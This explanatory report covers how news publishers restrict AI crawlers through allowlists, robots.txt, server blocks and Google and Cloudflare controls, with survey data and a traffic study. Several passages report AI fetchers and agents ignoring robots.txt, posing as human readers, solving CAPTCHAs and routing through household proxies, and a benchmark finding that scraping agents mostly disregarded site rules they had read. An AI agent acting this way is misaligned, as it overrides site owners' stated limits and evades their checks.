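Reuters uses its list mainly to sell content. The Atlantic does too, though it will accept readers instead of a fee. Time mainly wants visibility, and needs AI systems to read its articles so it has something to offer advertisers. Lower costs are a secondary benefit for Reuters, and neither magazine gives them as its main reason. The Journal's list, as Evans explained it, is closest to Reuters's.

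The three publishers would differ over an unlicensed AI search crawler that often cited their articles but sent them few readers. Time would have good reason to admit it, while The Atlantic's test would exclude it and Reuters would probably exclude it too. Their treatment of OpenAI's bots doesn't show this difference, because all three admit at least some of them.

### How many publishers do this

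Few publishers have gone as far as these three. In Known Agents' count, 2% of leading English-language publishers, or roughly 20 sites, disallow all bots by default. Deck reports that they include Bloomberg Law, Publishers Weekly and the technology news site The Register, as well as News Corp's newspapers and Reuters.

Refusing particular AI bots is much more common. In BuzzStream's survey of top British and American news sites, 79% blocked at least one training bot and 71% blocked at least one retrieval bot, which fetches pages for live answers. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reports a much lower figure for 11,100 popular websites of every kind. All of these surveys looked at robots.txt, so "blocked" here means that a site asked a bot to stay out.

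| Survey | Sites | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known Agents | 1,000 English-language publishers | all bots disallowed by default | about 2% |
| Zyte | 100 newspapers | whole site closed to bots by default | 3% |
| BuzzStream | nearly 100 top UK and US news sites | at least one training bot disallowed | 79% |
| BuzzStream | the same sites | at least one retrieval bot disallowed | 71% |
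| FT Strategies | 70 large publishers | at least one AI crawler restricted by name | 86% |
| Zyte | 100 newspapers | at least one AI crawler disallowed by name | 64% |
| Zyte | 11,100 popular sites of all kinds | at least one AI crawler disallowed by name | 12.7% |

The biggest gap, between 2% and 79%, arises because the surveys count different things. A site that disallows only GPTBot counts toward BuzzStream's 79% but not the 2%. Most large news sites disallow some known AI bots, but very few disallow unfamiliar ones.

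The choice of sites also matters. FT Strategies picked publishers to show a range of practices, including some involved in public discussions about AI licensing, and warns that they don't represent the whole industry. Zyte's 64% is a share of all the newspapers in its sample, including those with no robots.txt file. Among the 90 that have one, the share is 71%.

BuzzStream's figure for retrieval bots needs careful reading because it covers four bots, and the most widely disallowed, Claude-Web (66%), isn't among the three bots Anthropic now lists. Many of the rules against it may therefore have little effect. Only 49% of sites disallowed OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, and 40% disallowed ChatGPT-User.

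Compared bot by bot, the surveys have nearly identical results for Google-Extended, which 46% of BuzzStream's sites, 47% of FT Strategies' and 46% of Zyte's newspapers disallow. The share disallowing GPTBot ranges from 51% to 62%. The figures for OAI-SearchBot differ much more, with 49% in BuzzStream's survey but only 23% in FT Strategies' and 25% in Zyte's. FT Strategies' figure for OAI-SearchBot counts only full blocks, and BuzzStream's survey is at least six months older than FT Strategies'. Some publishers may also have reopened their sites to the crawler in the meantime, as the Journal did.

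FT Strategies found that 23 of the 70 publishers in its sample block GPTBot but allow OAI-SearchBot at least some access, a combination it calls the market's emerging default. This combination protects the publishers' archives from training but lets ChatGPT use their new reporting in its answers.

The share of sites that block every AI bot is less certain. BuzzStream puts it at 14% of its full sample, but Tobitt, using BuzzStream's data, lists 17 of the 50 biggest sites as blocking all 11 bots, and 17 sites are more than 14% of a sample of fewer than 100. The share that block at least one AI crawler has more clearly risen over the long term, from 58% in February 2024 (61 of the 106 biggest British and American news sites) to 82% in BuzzStream's survey.

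Default refusals are much more common across websites of all kinds than among newspapers. Zyte found that 27.2% of the 11,100 sites it examined disallow all bots through the asterisk group. Zyte can't tell how many did so because of AI, since some of these rules may long predate the dispute.

None of these surveys counts server-level blocks, so they miss publishers that block bots by default only at the server. They can also count rules that don't work. Anthony Katsur, the chief executive of IAB Tech Lab, which develops technical standards for online advertising, said his organisation had found many typos and faulty settings in publishers' robots.txt files.

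An allowlist also takes work to maintain. London said that Reuters's needs "constant care and feeding", and Time pays a company called ScalePost to manage its bots. Search Engine Journal doubts that smaller publishers, without Reuters's licences and newswire business, will get much in return. That probably helps explain the 2% figure, although the presence of Publishers Weekly and The Register shows that a publisher doesn't have to be very large to try it.

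## People Inc. and Bay City News: blocking bots at the server

Bots can ignore robots.txt, which is only a request, but a publisher can also block them by setting its server not to send them pages. People Inc., the American publisher of People magazine, and Bay City News, a small news organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, have both done this.

### How a server recognises a bot

The simplest check is the name in the User-Agent header. For example, a publisher can write a firewall rule that refuses any request whose header contains "GPTBot". Such rules can go out of date unnoticed. OpenAI launched the crawler as "GPTBot/1.0" and now gives "GPTBot/1.4" as its example. PPC Land points out that a rule that looks for version 1.0 therefore stopped matching some time ago.

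A bot's internet address is much harder to fake than its name, because the server sends its reply to that address. OpenAI's published list for GPTBot had 21 address ranges in August 2026, most of them in Microsoft's cloud. If a request carries GPTBot's name but comes from outside those ranges, the server can treat it as fake.

A cryptographic signature gives better proof of a bot's identity. Under a system called Web Bot Auth, the bot's operator holds a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The bot signs its requests with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public one. Nobody can forge the signature without the private key, and it stays valid if the bot moves to a new IP address. Cloudflare publishes keys this way for its own bot that reads robots.txt files.

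Some visitors send a browser's name, come from an unfamiliar address and don't sign their requests. The server has to classify them by their behaviour, such as how fast they request pages and whether they run the scripts a browser would run. It can also show them a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. The server may still block a reader by mistake.

An allowlist lets the server refuse any unlisted bot that identifies itself, but the server can't refuse every unlisted visitor, because that would also block readers' browsers.

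Blocking at the server stops some bots that never read robots.txt. When Chen and colleagues had their server return "forbidden" or "not found" errors, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers each stopped after one request, while xAI's sent between 4 and 14, several of them at once. A server-level block can therefore keep out ChatGPT-User, as long as the bot keeps identifying itself by name. However, the AI services also store failed fetches, so a page blocked by mistake may stay out of their answers after the publisher has fixed the problem.

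Publishers that use both robots.txt and server blocking have to keep the two consistent. OpenAI tells site owners that its crawlers must be allowed first by robots.txt and then by any bot protection service, so a firewall may still block a bot that robots.txt allows. Cloudflare's *Robotcop* describes a Cloudflare tool that converts a site's robots.txt rules for AI bots into a firewall rule when the owner clicks a button.

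Most popular websites have weak defences against bots. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 of them. All ten got into 65.3% of the sites, and only 2.4% of the sites had full protection (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). Publishers may be better protected than other sites. In its report for the second quarter of 2025, TollBit said the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots had risen 336% in a year.

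### People Inc. and the cost of scraping

People Inc. switched from a blocklist to an allowlist at the beginning of 2026, a few months before Dow Jones. Lindsay Van Kirk, its senior vice president of innovation, described the results at an industry event on 28 May. The company had gone from blocking roughly 2,100 user agents to more than 30,000, Digiday reported.

These figures count names, not companies or visits, since one operator can use many names and some names may have appeared only once. An allowlist blocks every name that isn't on it, so 30,000 is presumably the number of names that People Inc. or its supplier had on record. The old total is close to the number of AI-related bots that Known Agents tracks, so much of the increase probably came from obscure bots and software unrelated to AI.

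Some of that software was useful. People Inc. distributes articles by email, and the systems that do this check every link before publishing. The new default blocked these systems, and Van Kirk said it "broke all of our email syndications for about five minutes". This suggests that People Inc. was enforcing its list at the server, since a change to robots.txt would not have affected a link checker that never reads the file.

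Van Kirk doesn't expect the allowlist to keep every scraper out, but she argues that making scraping harder makes it less profitable. She said that blocking all bots by default delays most scrapers by two seconds, even if they eventually get the page. Some scrapers also have to pay for a home proxy network, which sends their requests through household internet connections so that they look like ordinary readers.

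Suppose, with invented figures, that a scraper sells 1,000 articles for $5 and spends $1 collecting them. If it needs household connections that cost another $3, its profit falls from $4 to $1. If delays also increase the time per page from one second to three, its program collects 1,200 pages an hour instead of 3,600. The scraper can make up the difference by running three copies of the program, but someone waiting for an answer based on one page still waits two seconds longer. Delay should therefore hurt companies that supply pages for live answers more than those that collect text for training.

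Higher scraping costs should help a publisher sell licences, but AI companies can spread the cost of getting around blocks more easily than publishers can raise it. Toshit Panigrahi, TollBit's chief executive, says in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* that most sites can use only one security provider because of the expense and delay, while AI companies can switch between dozens of scraping tools. Blocking one tool achieves little if another gets through. Van Kirk gave no figures for what scrapers now pay or how many have given up.

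There is also little evidence that blocking bots leads to licences. People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, says that blocking AI crawlers forces their operators into content deals, according to Crypto News Navigator. Van Kirk made a similar argument but did not name a licence that followed the switch to an allowlist. AI companies were already signing deals with large publishers that did not block bots by default, including News Corp, so a deal signed after a block may not have resulted from it.

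The company makes one large exception to its policy and still admits Google's crawlers because it depends on Google's search traffic, according to ATDb's *People Inc. CEO* (2026).

### Bay City News and other small sites

Bay City News had to deal with AI bots without a large publisher's resources. Nakashima (2026) reported that the bots ignored the newsroom's instruction to stay out and that it then found a way to block them, in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, published on 20 November on the organisation's Local News Matters site. Nakashima complains that AI services repurpose journalism for their users without giving credit. A newsroom of this size is unlikely to get a licence like News Corp's, so blocking has to be worth the trouble even if no AI company ever offers to pay.

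PatronView, a database of donors to philanthropy, is an example of how much bot traffic a small operator can face, though it isn't a newsroom and its 1.5 million pages give crawlers far more to collect than most local papers would. *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026), by PatronView's owner, reports that bots loaded 214 pages for every one loaded by a person in the week of publication. On one day, bots from China made 3.6 million requests, or about 42 a second. Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day, enough to cover the whole site in 13 days, and had never sent it a visitor.

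After a year of experiments, the owner relies on firewall rules and a CAPTCHA. Only 0.24% of the visitors who get the CAPTCHA solve it, and the owner says the bots don't try. This rate isn't enough to judge how well the filter works, because it doesn't measure how many people gave up on the puzzle or how many bots avoided it by looking human.

### Two measures of compliance

Publishers would need firewalls less if bots generally obeyed robots.txt, but the two most prominent measurements seem to disagree about whether they do. TollBit reported that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt, while Known Agents reports that bots follow it 98.5% of the time.

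| | TollBit | Known Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result | 30% of scrapes broke the rules | bots followed the rules 98.5% of the time |
| Period | last quarter of 2025 | current reading of a continuously updated index |
| Bots | AI bots | bots of all kinds |
| Sites | publishers in TollBit's network | more than 5,000 sites using Known Agents' products |
| User-triggered fetchers | included | included, but only 3.8% of bot traffic |
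| What the company sells | a paywall for bots, access controls, licensed access | bot analytics, automatic robots.txt files |

Most of the gap could come from which bots each source counts. Search engine and search marketing crawlers make up more than 40% of the bot traffic in Known Agents' index, while user-triggered fetchers make up very little. TollBit counts only AI bots, so fetchers whose operators claim an exemption from robots.txt affect its figure much more. In the same quarter, 42% of ChatGPT-User's scrapes were of sites that had disallowed it.

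Of 1,000 bot visits in Known Agents' mix, about 38 would come from user-triggered fetchers. If 42% of those 38 visits broke the rules and every other visit followed them, the 16 violations would leave a compliance rate of 98.4%. This assumes that Known Agents calculates its rate from all bot visits and that other fetchers behave like ChatGPT-User. Neither assumption is certain, but the example shows that both companies' figures could be accurate.

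The choice of sites also matters, because a bot can't break a rule on a site that has none for it. News publishers disallow AI bots far more often than most websites do. Known Agents' customers can connect their sites for free, including through a WordPress plugin, so its sample probably contains many small sites with few rules.

TollBit's figure rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025 and 30% by the end of that year. Part of the increase comes from a change in the kinds of bots visiting. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls fell by around 15%, while visits by bots that fetch pages for live answers rose by about 33%. Those changes are too small to explain the whole rise. Publishers also added rules over this period, which turned some previously permitted visits into violations.

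The latest edition, TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), covers the first half of 2026. Its 15% figure for European page fetchers is a different measure, so it doesn't continue this series. Like ChatGPT-User, Bytespider (owned by ByteDance, which also owns TikTok) and Youbot often reached disallowed pages, doing so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. Only 9% of European sites disallowed Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. PPC Land notes that a low violation count for a newer fetcher may only show that few sites have named it.

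Each company also has a commercial interest in its result. TollBit's paywall is more attractive if bots ignore robots.txt, and Known Agents' automatic robots.txt files are more attractive if bots obey it.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that most AI companies respected robots.txt on the researchers' own servers, although several apps and crawlers did not, including some of Meta's. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested AI agents on website scraping tasks and found that reading a site's rules did not make them more likely to comply. GPT fetched robots.txt every time and the terms of use 82.8% of the time, but its compliance rate was 14.2%. Because these agents had been given a scraping task, the result is little evidence of how GPTBot and other large crawlers behave, but it weakens the case for treating a request for robots.txt as a sign that a bot will obey it.

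On this evidence, a publisher can expect most declared crawlers to obey a default disallow and many user-triggered fetchers to ignore it.

### Bots that pass as readers

Neither company can measure compliance by bots that it mistakes for people. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) names Perplexity's Comet browser and the scraping tool Firecrawl as examples. They look like Chrome in a site's logs, load advertisements and solve CAPTCHAs. Their requests are counted as human visits, so they are missing from both the count of violations and the total bot visits.

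Bots disguised as readers could change a compliance rate substantially. If a publisher identifies 100 AI bot requests and 30 break its rules, the violation rate is 30%. If disguised bots made another 50 requests for disallowed pages, the true rate would be 80 out of 150, or 53%. Nobody knows how many requests are hidden this way, so neither 30% nor 98.5% describes all bots.

Checking IP addresses doesn't solve this. Chen and colleagues looked up 100 random requests from xAI's fetcher and found that only 38 came from hosting companies, so most did not come from data centres. They could identify the requests as xAI's only by the tags in the URLs. Cloudflare used a similar trap to expose Perplexity's undeclared fetcher, but a newspaper can't set one for every article it publishes.

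Companies that scrape on behalf of others add to the problem. TollBit (2026), which keeps an index of these suppliers, reports that many of their tools don't follow robots.txt by default. In September 2026, 300 publishing executives took a bill to Washington that would make AI scraping bots identify themselves (Rijo, 2026, *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are*). Such a law could help with companies that American courts can reach, but would probably do little about anonymous scrapers abroad.

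### Whether Dow Jones also blocks at the server

Dow Jones announced a change to robots.txt, and none of the reporting on it mentions a server-level block, whereas Reuters told Digiday that it also uses server-level enforcement. This is only weak evidence that Dow Jones has no such block, because a publisher has little reason to tell scrapers about its defences. Dow Jones may well have blocked some bots at the server for years.

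If the new default relies on robots.txt alone, it will mainly keep out declared crawlers. It won't stop xAI's fetcher, which never requests the file, or Perplexity's, which Perplexity claims is exempt. ChatGPT-User is less of a concern for the Journal because it is very probably on the approved list. The Journal's paywall may stop the other fetchers, but free articles, including those on MarketWatch, remain exposed.

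The default will also affect how Dow Jones measures compliance. Because every unlisted bot is now disallowed, recorded violations could rise even if no bot changes its behaviour.

Dow Jones has already decided which bots to approve, so it could enforce its policy by using that list in a firewall and verifying the bots by IP address or signature. It would first need to find the link checkers and other useful software that never read robots.txt, or it could repeat People Inc.'s mistake.

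## Google and Cloudflare: crawlers that serve both search and AI

Even a well-enforced approved list controls only which bots may fetch a page, not what their operators do with the copies. This matters most for Googlebot, which a news site has to allow if it wants readers from Google Search. Google uses the pages Googlebot collects both in its ordinary search results and in AI products that can answer a reader's question without the reader visiting the site.

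Googlebot is a mixed-use crawler, meaning that it serves both search and AI. The other big ones are Microsoft's Bingbot and Apple's Applebot. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* reproduces Cloudflare's breakdown of why bots crawl the web, in which training accounts for 51.8% of crawling, mixed use for 36.6% and search alone for 8.6%. A publisher that admitted only pure search crawlers would lose Google and Bing, and with them most of the readers who find it through search.

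### What Google does with a copied article

When Googlebot copies a Journal article about oil prices, Google can list the article in its ordinary search results. It can also use the text to write an AI Overview, or an answer in AI Mode, the version of Google Search that works like a chatbot. If someone asks the Gemini chatbot about oil, Google can give Gemini the text to base its answer on, which Google calls grounding. Google can also train future Gemini models on the article.

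Googlebot visits the Journal's server to index its pages, and Google later builds AI answers from that index. As Fox points out, nothing crawls the site when Google builds an answer. A firewall then has no request to block, so the publisher depends on the settings Google offers.

| Control | What it keeps the text out of | What the site loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disallowing Googlebot in robots.txt | Google Search, including its AI features | most visitors from Google Search |
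| "noindex" tag on a page | Google Search, including its AI features | search visitors to that page |
| "nosnippet" and similar tags | AI Overviews and AI Mode, fully or in part | some or all of the preview text under its ordinary links |
| Disallowing Google-Extended in robots.txt | Gemini training and Gemini's grounded answers | links and clicks from those answers |
| Search generative AI control | AI Overviews and AI Mode | links and clicks from those features |

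Google-Extended has no crawler of its own. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Googlebot fetches the page as usual and Google's other systems check the rule before using the copy. A publisher can apply the rule to part of a site, for example to let Gemini use its archive but not its current reporting. But the rule covers both training and grounding, so a publisher can't keep an article out of Gemini's training and still have Gemini cite it. In BuzzStream's survey, 58% of the American news sites disallowed Google-Extended, compared with 29% of the British ones.

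Google introduced the last control in the table, which is also the newest, in June 2026. Before then, a publisher that wanted to stay in ordinary search but out of AI Overviews had to use the snippet tags, which also remove the preview from its ordinary links. Google first tested the new control on a small group of British sites and had extended it to all websites by 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). Site owners can set it for a whole domain or one section in Search Console, Google's service for managing a site's presence in search. Exclusion generally takes a few days. The control doesn't affect training, and Google's *Search generative AI control* refers owners to Google-Extended for that.

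### The Journal's choices

Dow Jones can therefore admit Googlebot and still keep the Journal out of Google's AI summaries. Doing so would fit the company's stated reasons for its policy, but none of the coverage reports whether it has. Its robots.txt file doesn't show this either, because Search Console settings are private. Google includes every site unless the owner changes the setting.

A separate robots.txt name, Google-Extended, controls whether Google can use a site's content for Gemini's training and grounding. If the Journal's approved list leaves it out, the default disallow presumably covers it, and Google should already be keeping the Journal's articles out of both.

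How much a site loses by opting out of AI Overviews depends on the article. Google warns site owners that its AI features will still show content from other sites, which may resemble their own. If the Journal opted out, an AI Overview about oil prices would draw on other outlets, and the Journal would lose its link without bringing back the readers who stop at the summary. Opting out makes more sense for work that other outlets can't easily replace, such as a columnist's argument or the details of a long investigation. The Journal could exclude its opinion section now, if those articles share a directory, but it can't yet choose article by article.

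### Cloudflare's threat to block Googlebot

Cloudflare has tried to make the operators of mixed-use crawlers, which serve both search and AI, separate the two uses. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Roger Lynch, the chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, called this "a game-changer for publishers" in Cloudflare's announcement. But the block did not apply to mixed-use crawlers, because blocking them could have made customers lose their place in search results.

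A year later, on 1 July 2026, Cloudflare gave all its customers separate controls for three kinds of bot activity (Cloudflare, *Your site, your rules*, 2026). "Search" covers crawling to build a search index, "Training" covers crawling to train a model, and "Agent" covers software that fetches a page on a person's behalf. From 15 September, new sites would block Training and Agent bots by default on pages with advertisements.

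Cloudflare also announced that it would start applying the strictest relevant rule to bots with more than one purpose, so a site that blocked Training would also block Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot. This included sites whose owners had turned on an older switch called "Block AI bots". An owner who had forgotten about that switch could have stopped Google from crawling the site for search.

Cloudflare also made an argument about competition. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reported Cloudflare's claim that the largest search engine could reach about twice as much information as leading AI companies. Many sites block an AI company's training crawler, but few can do without Googlebot, which also crawls for search. The software developer Simon Willison called the shared crawler "deeply unfair" for this reason, and because, he said, a site couldn't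 refuse training without leaving search. His complaint about training is too strong in Google's case, since Google-Extended has let sites refuse Gemini training since 2023. The point about competition is stronger for AI answers, because the control that separates them from search was still in limited testing when Willison wrote.

The plan would have put pressure on Google by putting Cloudflare's own customers at risk. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 17% of the sites on Cloudflare's network block AI training and under 1% block search. At least 16 of every 17 sites that block training had therefore not chosen to block search, but the July rule would have blocked it anyway. Google would have lost pages from its index, and those sites would have lost a major source of readers.

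### The September compromise

Cloudflare backed away from the plan in two steps. On 21 August it introduced a tool that writes a site's preferences into robots.txt, along with a setting that refuses training without blocking mixed-use crawlers. To keep their access under that setting, operators had to give Cloudflare more information about how they use the data, as PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* explains. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose crawlers it now labels "Accountable". Site owners have four settings for training:

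| Setting | Training-only crawlers, such as GPTBot | Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | admitted | admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | blocked | admitted, with a request in robots.txt not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | blocked on those pages | blocked on those pages |
| Block | blocked | blocked, including for search |

Cloudflare now turns customers' existing training blocks into a robots.txt rule, so those sites stay in search. Fox warns that the strictest setting, "Block" for training, also stops the three search crawlers, which an owner who doesn't read the details could still miss. Rijo found that one of Cloudflare's help pages still described the July plan.

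The compromise gave Cloudflare less than it had wanted. Google, Microsoft and Apple each still use one crawler for both search and AI, and they still receive the pages. Cloudflare can stop GPTBot at the server, but with Googlebot it can only pass on the publisher's request and rely on Google to follow it. Cloudflare concedes that "a robots.txt directive alone cannot solve this problem" and says it will publish reports on what each operator does. Those reports can cover a crawler's visits, but an outsider would find it much harder to tell whether Google had left a particular article out of a training run.

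### The shared rule against AI training

Six weeks after the compromise, on 30 October, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to follow a single robots.txt rule against AI training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the specification and submitted it to the IETF the same day. It is still a draft. A site that wants to refuse training everywhere except in its press kit would write:

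```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use where a crawler's name would normally go, and the rest follows the ordinary rules for paths. Google's software discards any robots.txt line it doesn't recognise, so a new kind of line would have needed new software to read it. Kelley's approach avoids this problem because existing software can already read this group, though companies still have to decide to act on it.

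Microsoft will follow the rule from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to in early 2027, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. OpenAI says it will do so "in the coming months", and Anthropic has started work without giving a date. Apple, which is part of Cloudflare's arrangement, is not among the four. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that nothing forces any of them to comply.

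Microsoft currently treats two page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out, but will stop doing so on 1 March 2027. Publishers that rely on these tags could lose their opt-out if they don't switch to the new method during the one month in which both work.

Under the new rule, "Disallow: /" for all bots does not count as a refusal of AI training, because the asterisk group never matches the training name, according to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. This makes little difference for bots that aren't on the Journal's list, because they may not fetch the articles anyway. But the crawlers on the list may fetch them, and no general rule prohibits training on them. To refuse training, Dow Jones would have to add a separate group for the training name.

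Adding the shared rule might change little at the Journal. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes John Mueller of Google, who explains that Google will treat the rule as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site has a specific rule for that name. If the Journal already refuses Google-Extended, nothing changes at Google. OpenAI and Microsoft have licences with News Corp, and the default disallow already covers Anthropic's crawlers unless Dow Jones has approved them. A general refusal of training would be somewhat inconsistent with OpenAI's licence to train, although the contract presumably takes priority.

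The rule could still be worth adding for Europe, where a refusal that names AI training should be harder to dispute than a plain "Disallow". Mueller also says the proposal is consistent with the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

The rule covers only training. As specification.website's *Content Signals in robots.txt* notes, it doesn't apply to search or to the use of articles in AI answers. It also doesn't keep out agents that open pages for a user. Google is a partial exception because it will also stop using the site's pages to ground Gemini's answers, but AI Overviews and AI Mode will continue to use them. Content Signals, an experimental alternative, lets a site state preferences about search and AI answers too, but most crawlers ignore it. For a newspaper, the rule's failure to cover AI answers is probably a more serious problem than any doubt about compliance, because those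 answers compete with today's articles.

### Britain's requirement

Google developed the control that keeps sites out of AI Overviews partly because of pressure from Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a designation that lets the regulator set rules for Google's conduct. The CMA proposed rules for publishers' content in January 2026. Google replied in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it had offered publishers a range of controls for years, and that the subject was complex because it affects how people find information and how websites get found. In March Google said it was developing a way to opt out of the AI features in Search.

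The final decision, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), took legal effect on 3 June. Google must let publishers withhold their search content from its AI products, for both grounding and training, and may not rank a site lower in ordinary search results for opting out. It must also credit publishers clearly in AI answers and give them detailed figures on how users engage with their content there. According to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*, Google told the CMA that it could offer control over single pages but needed the nine-month implementation period, which would end in early March 2027. Google also said that it couldn't remove content already in its models, and the CMA did not require it to.

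Fortune (2026) reported that the decision defines a publisher as anyone whose web content is available to people in Britain. The Journal fits that definition even though its owner is American. Google offers the main control worldwide, so the Journal has it anyway.

### Why publishers hesitate to opt out

Publishers told the CMA that a right to opt out might not be safe to use, because AI Overviews appear so prominently on the results page that a publisher may feel it has to be in them. For that reason, several wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Many also asked for separate controls over training and grounding, so that they could bargain over each use. The CMA wasn't convinced that more detailed controls were needed, but it agreed to cover fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular task, after publishers warned that Google could otherwise use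 it to get around an opt-out from grounding.

Google says that sites that opt out will get no traffic from its AI features, but that it won't use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search, according to Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results*. This addresses the fear that Google would rank sites lower for opting out, but the AI summary still stays at the top of the page.

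Suppose, with invented figures, that a results page without an AI Overview would send a newspaper 100 visitors a day. With an AI Overview, the ordinary link brings 60 and a link in the summary brings 10. If only this newspaper opts out, Google writes the summary from its rivals' articles, and the newspaper's daily visitors fall from 70 to 60. If every newspaper with the story opted out, Google might have too little to summarise, and the newspaper could get its 100 visitors back. Each newspaper therefore has a reason to stay in, even if they would all do better by opting out together.

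A publisher also needs its own version of these numbers. Southern (2026), in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data*, observed that when Google began offering the control in June, it did not provide the click data a site needs to decide whether to use it. Google has since released a report on sites' performance in its AI features worldwide, and the CMA's requirement for engagement figures should also help. Meanwhile, a publisher could exclude one section of its site for a few weeks and compare that section's traffic with the rest of the site's.

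The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google. That seems plausible for a publisher with exclusive material, but less so for one whose articles resemble everyone else's. The regulator considered making Google use separate crawlers, which is close to what Cloudflare wanted, but chose controls instead. It says it will bring forward further measures if publishers still don't get a fair exchange of value.

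### The Penske and Chegg ruling

American publishers sought a similar result in court. In 2025, Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, and Chegg, an education technology company, sued Google under US antitrust law. They argued that Google used its dominance in search to make them choose between letting it use their work in AI Overviews without payment and risking lower visibility in search. They said this was reducing their traffic and damaging the advertising and subscription businesses that depended on it.

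Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026. *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes him, via Reuters, as writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate". Publishers had long expected Google to send them readers in return for letting it copy their pages. Mehta found that this expectation was not an agreement that antitrust law protects, according to *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (PYMNTS, 2026). He acknowledged that publishers were under financial pressure but said antitrust law was no substitute for legislation on the economic effects of new technology.

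Judge Mehta ruled against Google in a major 2024 case about its dominance in search, so his dismissal of this case is a serious setback for the argument that a mixed-use crawler is an abuse of monopoly. The dismissal doesn't settle whether AI Overviews infringe copyright, but it means that American publishers currently have no court-backed right to separate search from AI. They can use the new control because Google chose to extend it beyond Britain, and Google could presumably withdraw it from American sites.

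PYMNTS cites reporting that Google has begun a pilot that pays roughly 100 publishers for their contributions to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. A similar deal would be in Dow Jones's interest because it would make Google a partner like OpenAI instead of an exception to the publisher's blocking policy. A publisher that can credibly leave AI Overviews should be able to negotiate a higher payment.

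### Google's agent

None of these controls is designed for Google-Agent, the name that Google's AI agents use when they browse the web and carry out tasks for someone, such as comparing products, adding one to a shopping cart or making a booking. Google has documented it since March 2026 and classes it as a user-triggered fetcher, so robots.txt generally doesn't apply to it. The Journal's default disallow won't keep it out, whether or not the name is on the approved list.

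Rijo (2026) explains in *Google lists six ways sites still block its AI agent* that the agent identifies itself. Every request includes "Google-Agent" in its header and comes from a published list of internet addresses, and some requests also carry a cryptographic signature. On 17 November Google published a guide for site owners who want to let the agent in. It lists reasons a firewall may still block the agent, including CAPTCHAs and limits on the number of requests from one address, which the agent can exceed because many users' requests come from the same Google addresses.

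The same details make the agent easy to block. A publisher can refuse requests with that name at the server, and unlike a block on Googlebot, this needn't reduce its search traffic. But the request may be made for a subscriber who has asked for help with something on the site, so Dow Jones would have to decide whether to block that reader's software.

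## What blocking costs: traffic, archives and the sources AI relies on

A news site that disallows AI bots may lose some human readers, even if it still allows search engines. The most careful estimate of that loss comes from *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, by two business school researchers, Zhao and Berman (2026). They studied 30 large news sites, including The Wall Street Journal, MarketWatch, Reuters and the BBC. Of the 30, 24 eventually disallowed at least one AI bot in robots.txt, mostly in mid-to-late 2023.

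### How the traffic study worked

Traffic to news sites was already falling in 2023, so simply comparing traffic before and after blocking would be misleading. Zhao and Berman used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in traffic at sites that blocked with the change over the same weeks at sites that didn't.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a newspaper's weekly visits fall 10%, from 1,000,000 to 900,000, after it blocks AI bots. Over the same period, visits to a similar newspaper that blocks nothing fall 3%, from 500,000 to 485,000. The second newspaper shows roughly what would have happened to the first without a block, so the method attributes the remaining 7 percentage points to blocking. This works only if traffic to both newspapers would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. If the first newspaper also lost its most popular columnist that month, the method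 would wrongly attribute the loss of that columnist's readers to blocking.

Zhao and Berman compared each blocking site with the six that never blocked and with those that had not blocked yet. Their main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, because falling search traffic after that date would have been hard to separate from the effect of blocking. They measured visits with three commercial datasets:

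| Dataset | What it measures | Estimated change within six weeks | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimilarWeb | total visits worldwide | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | visits, with an attempt to filter out bots | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | desktop browsing by a panel of American households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

(The percentages are conversions of the logarithms that Zhao and Berman report.)

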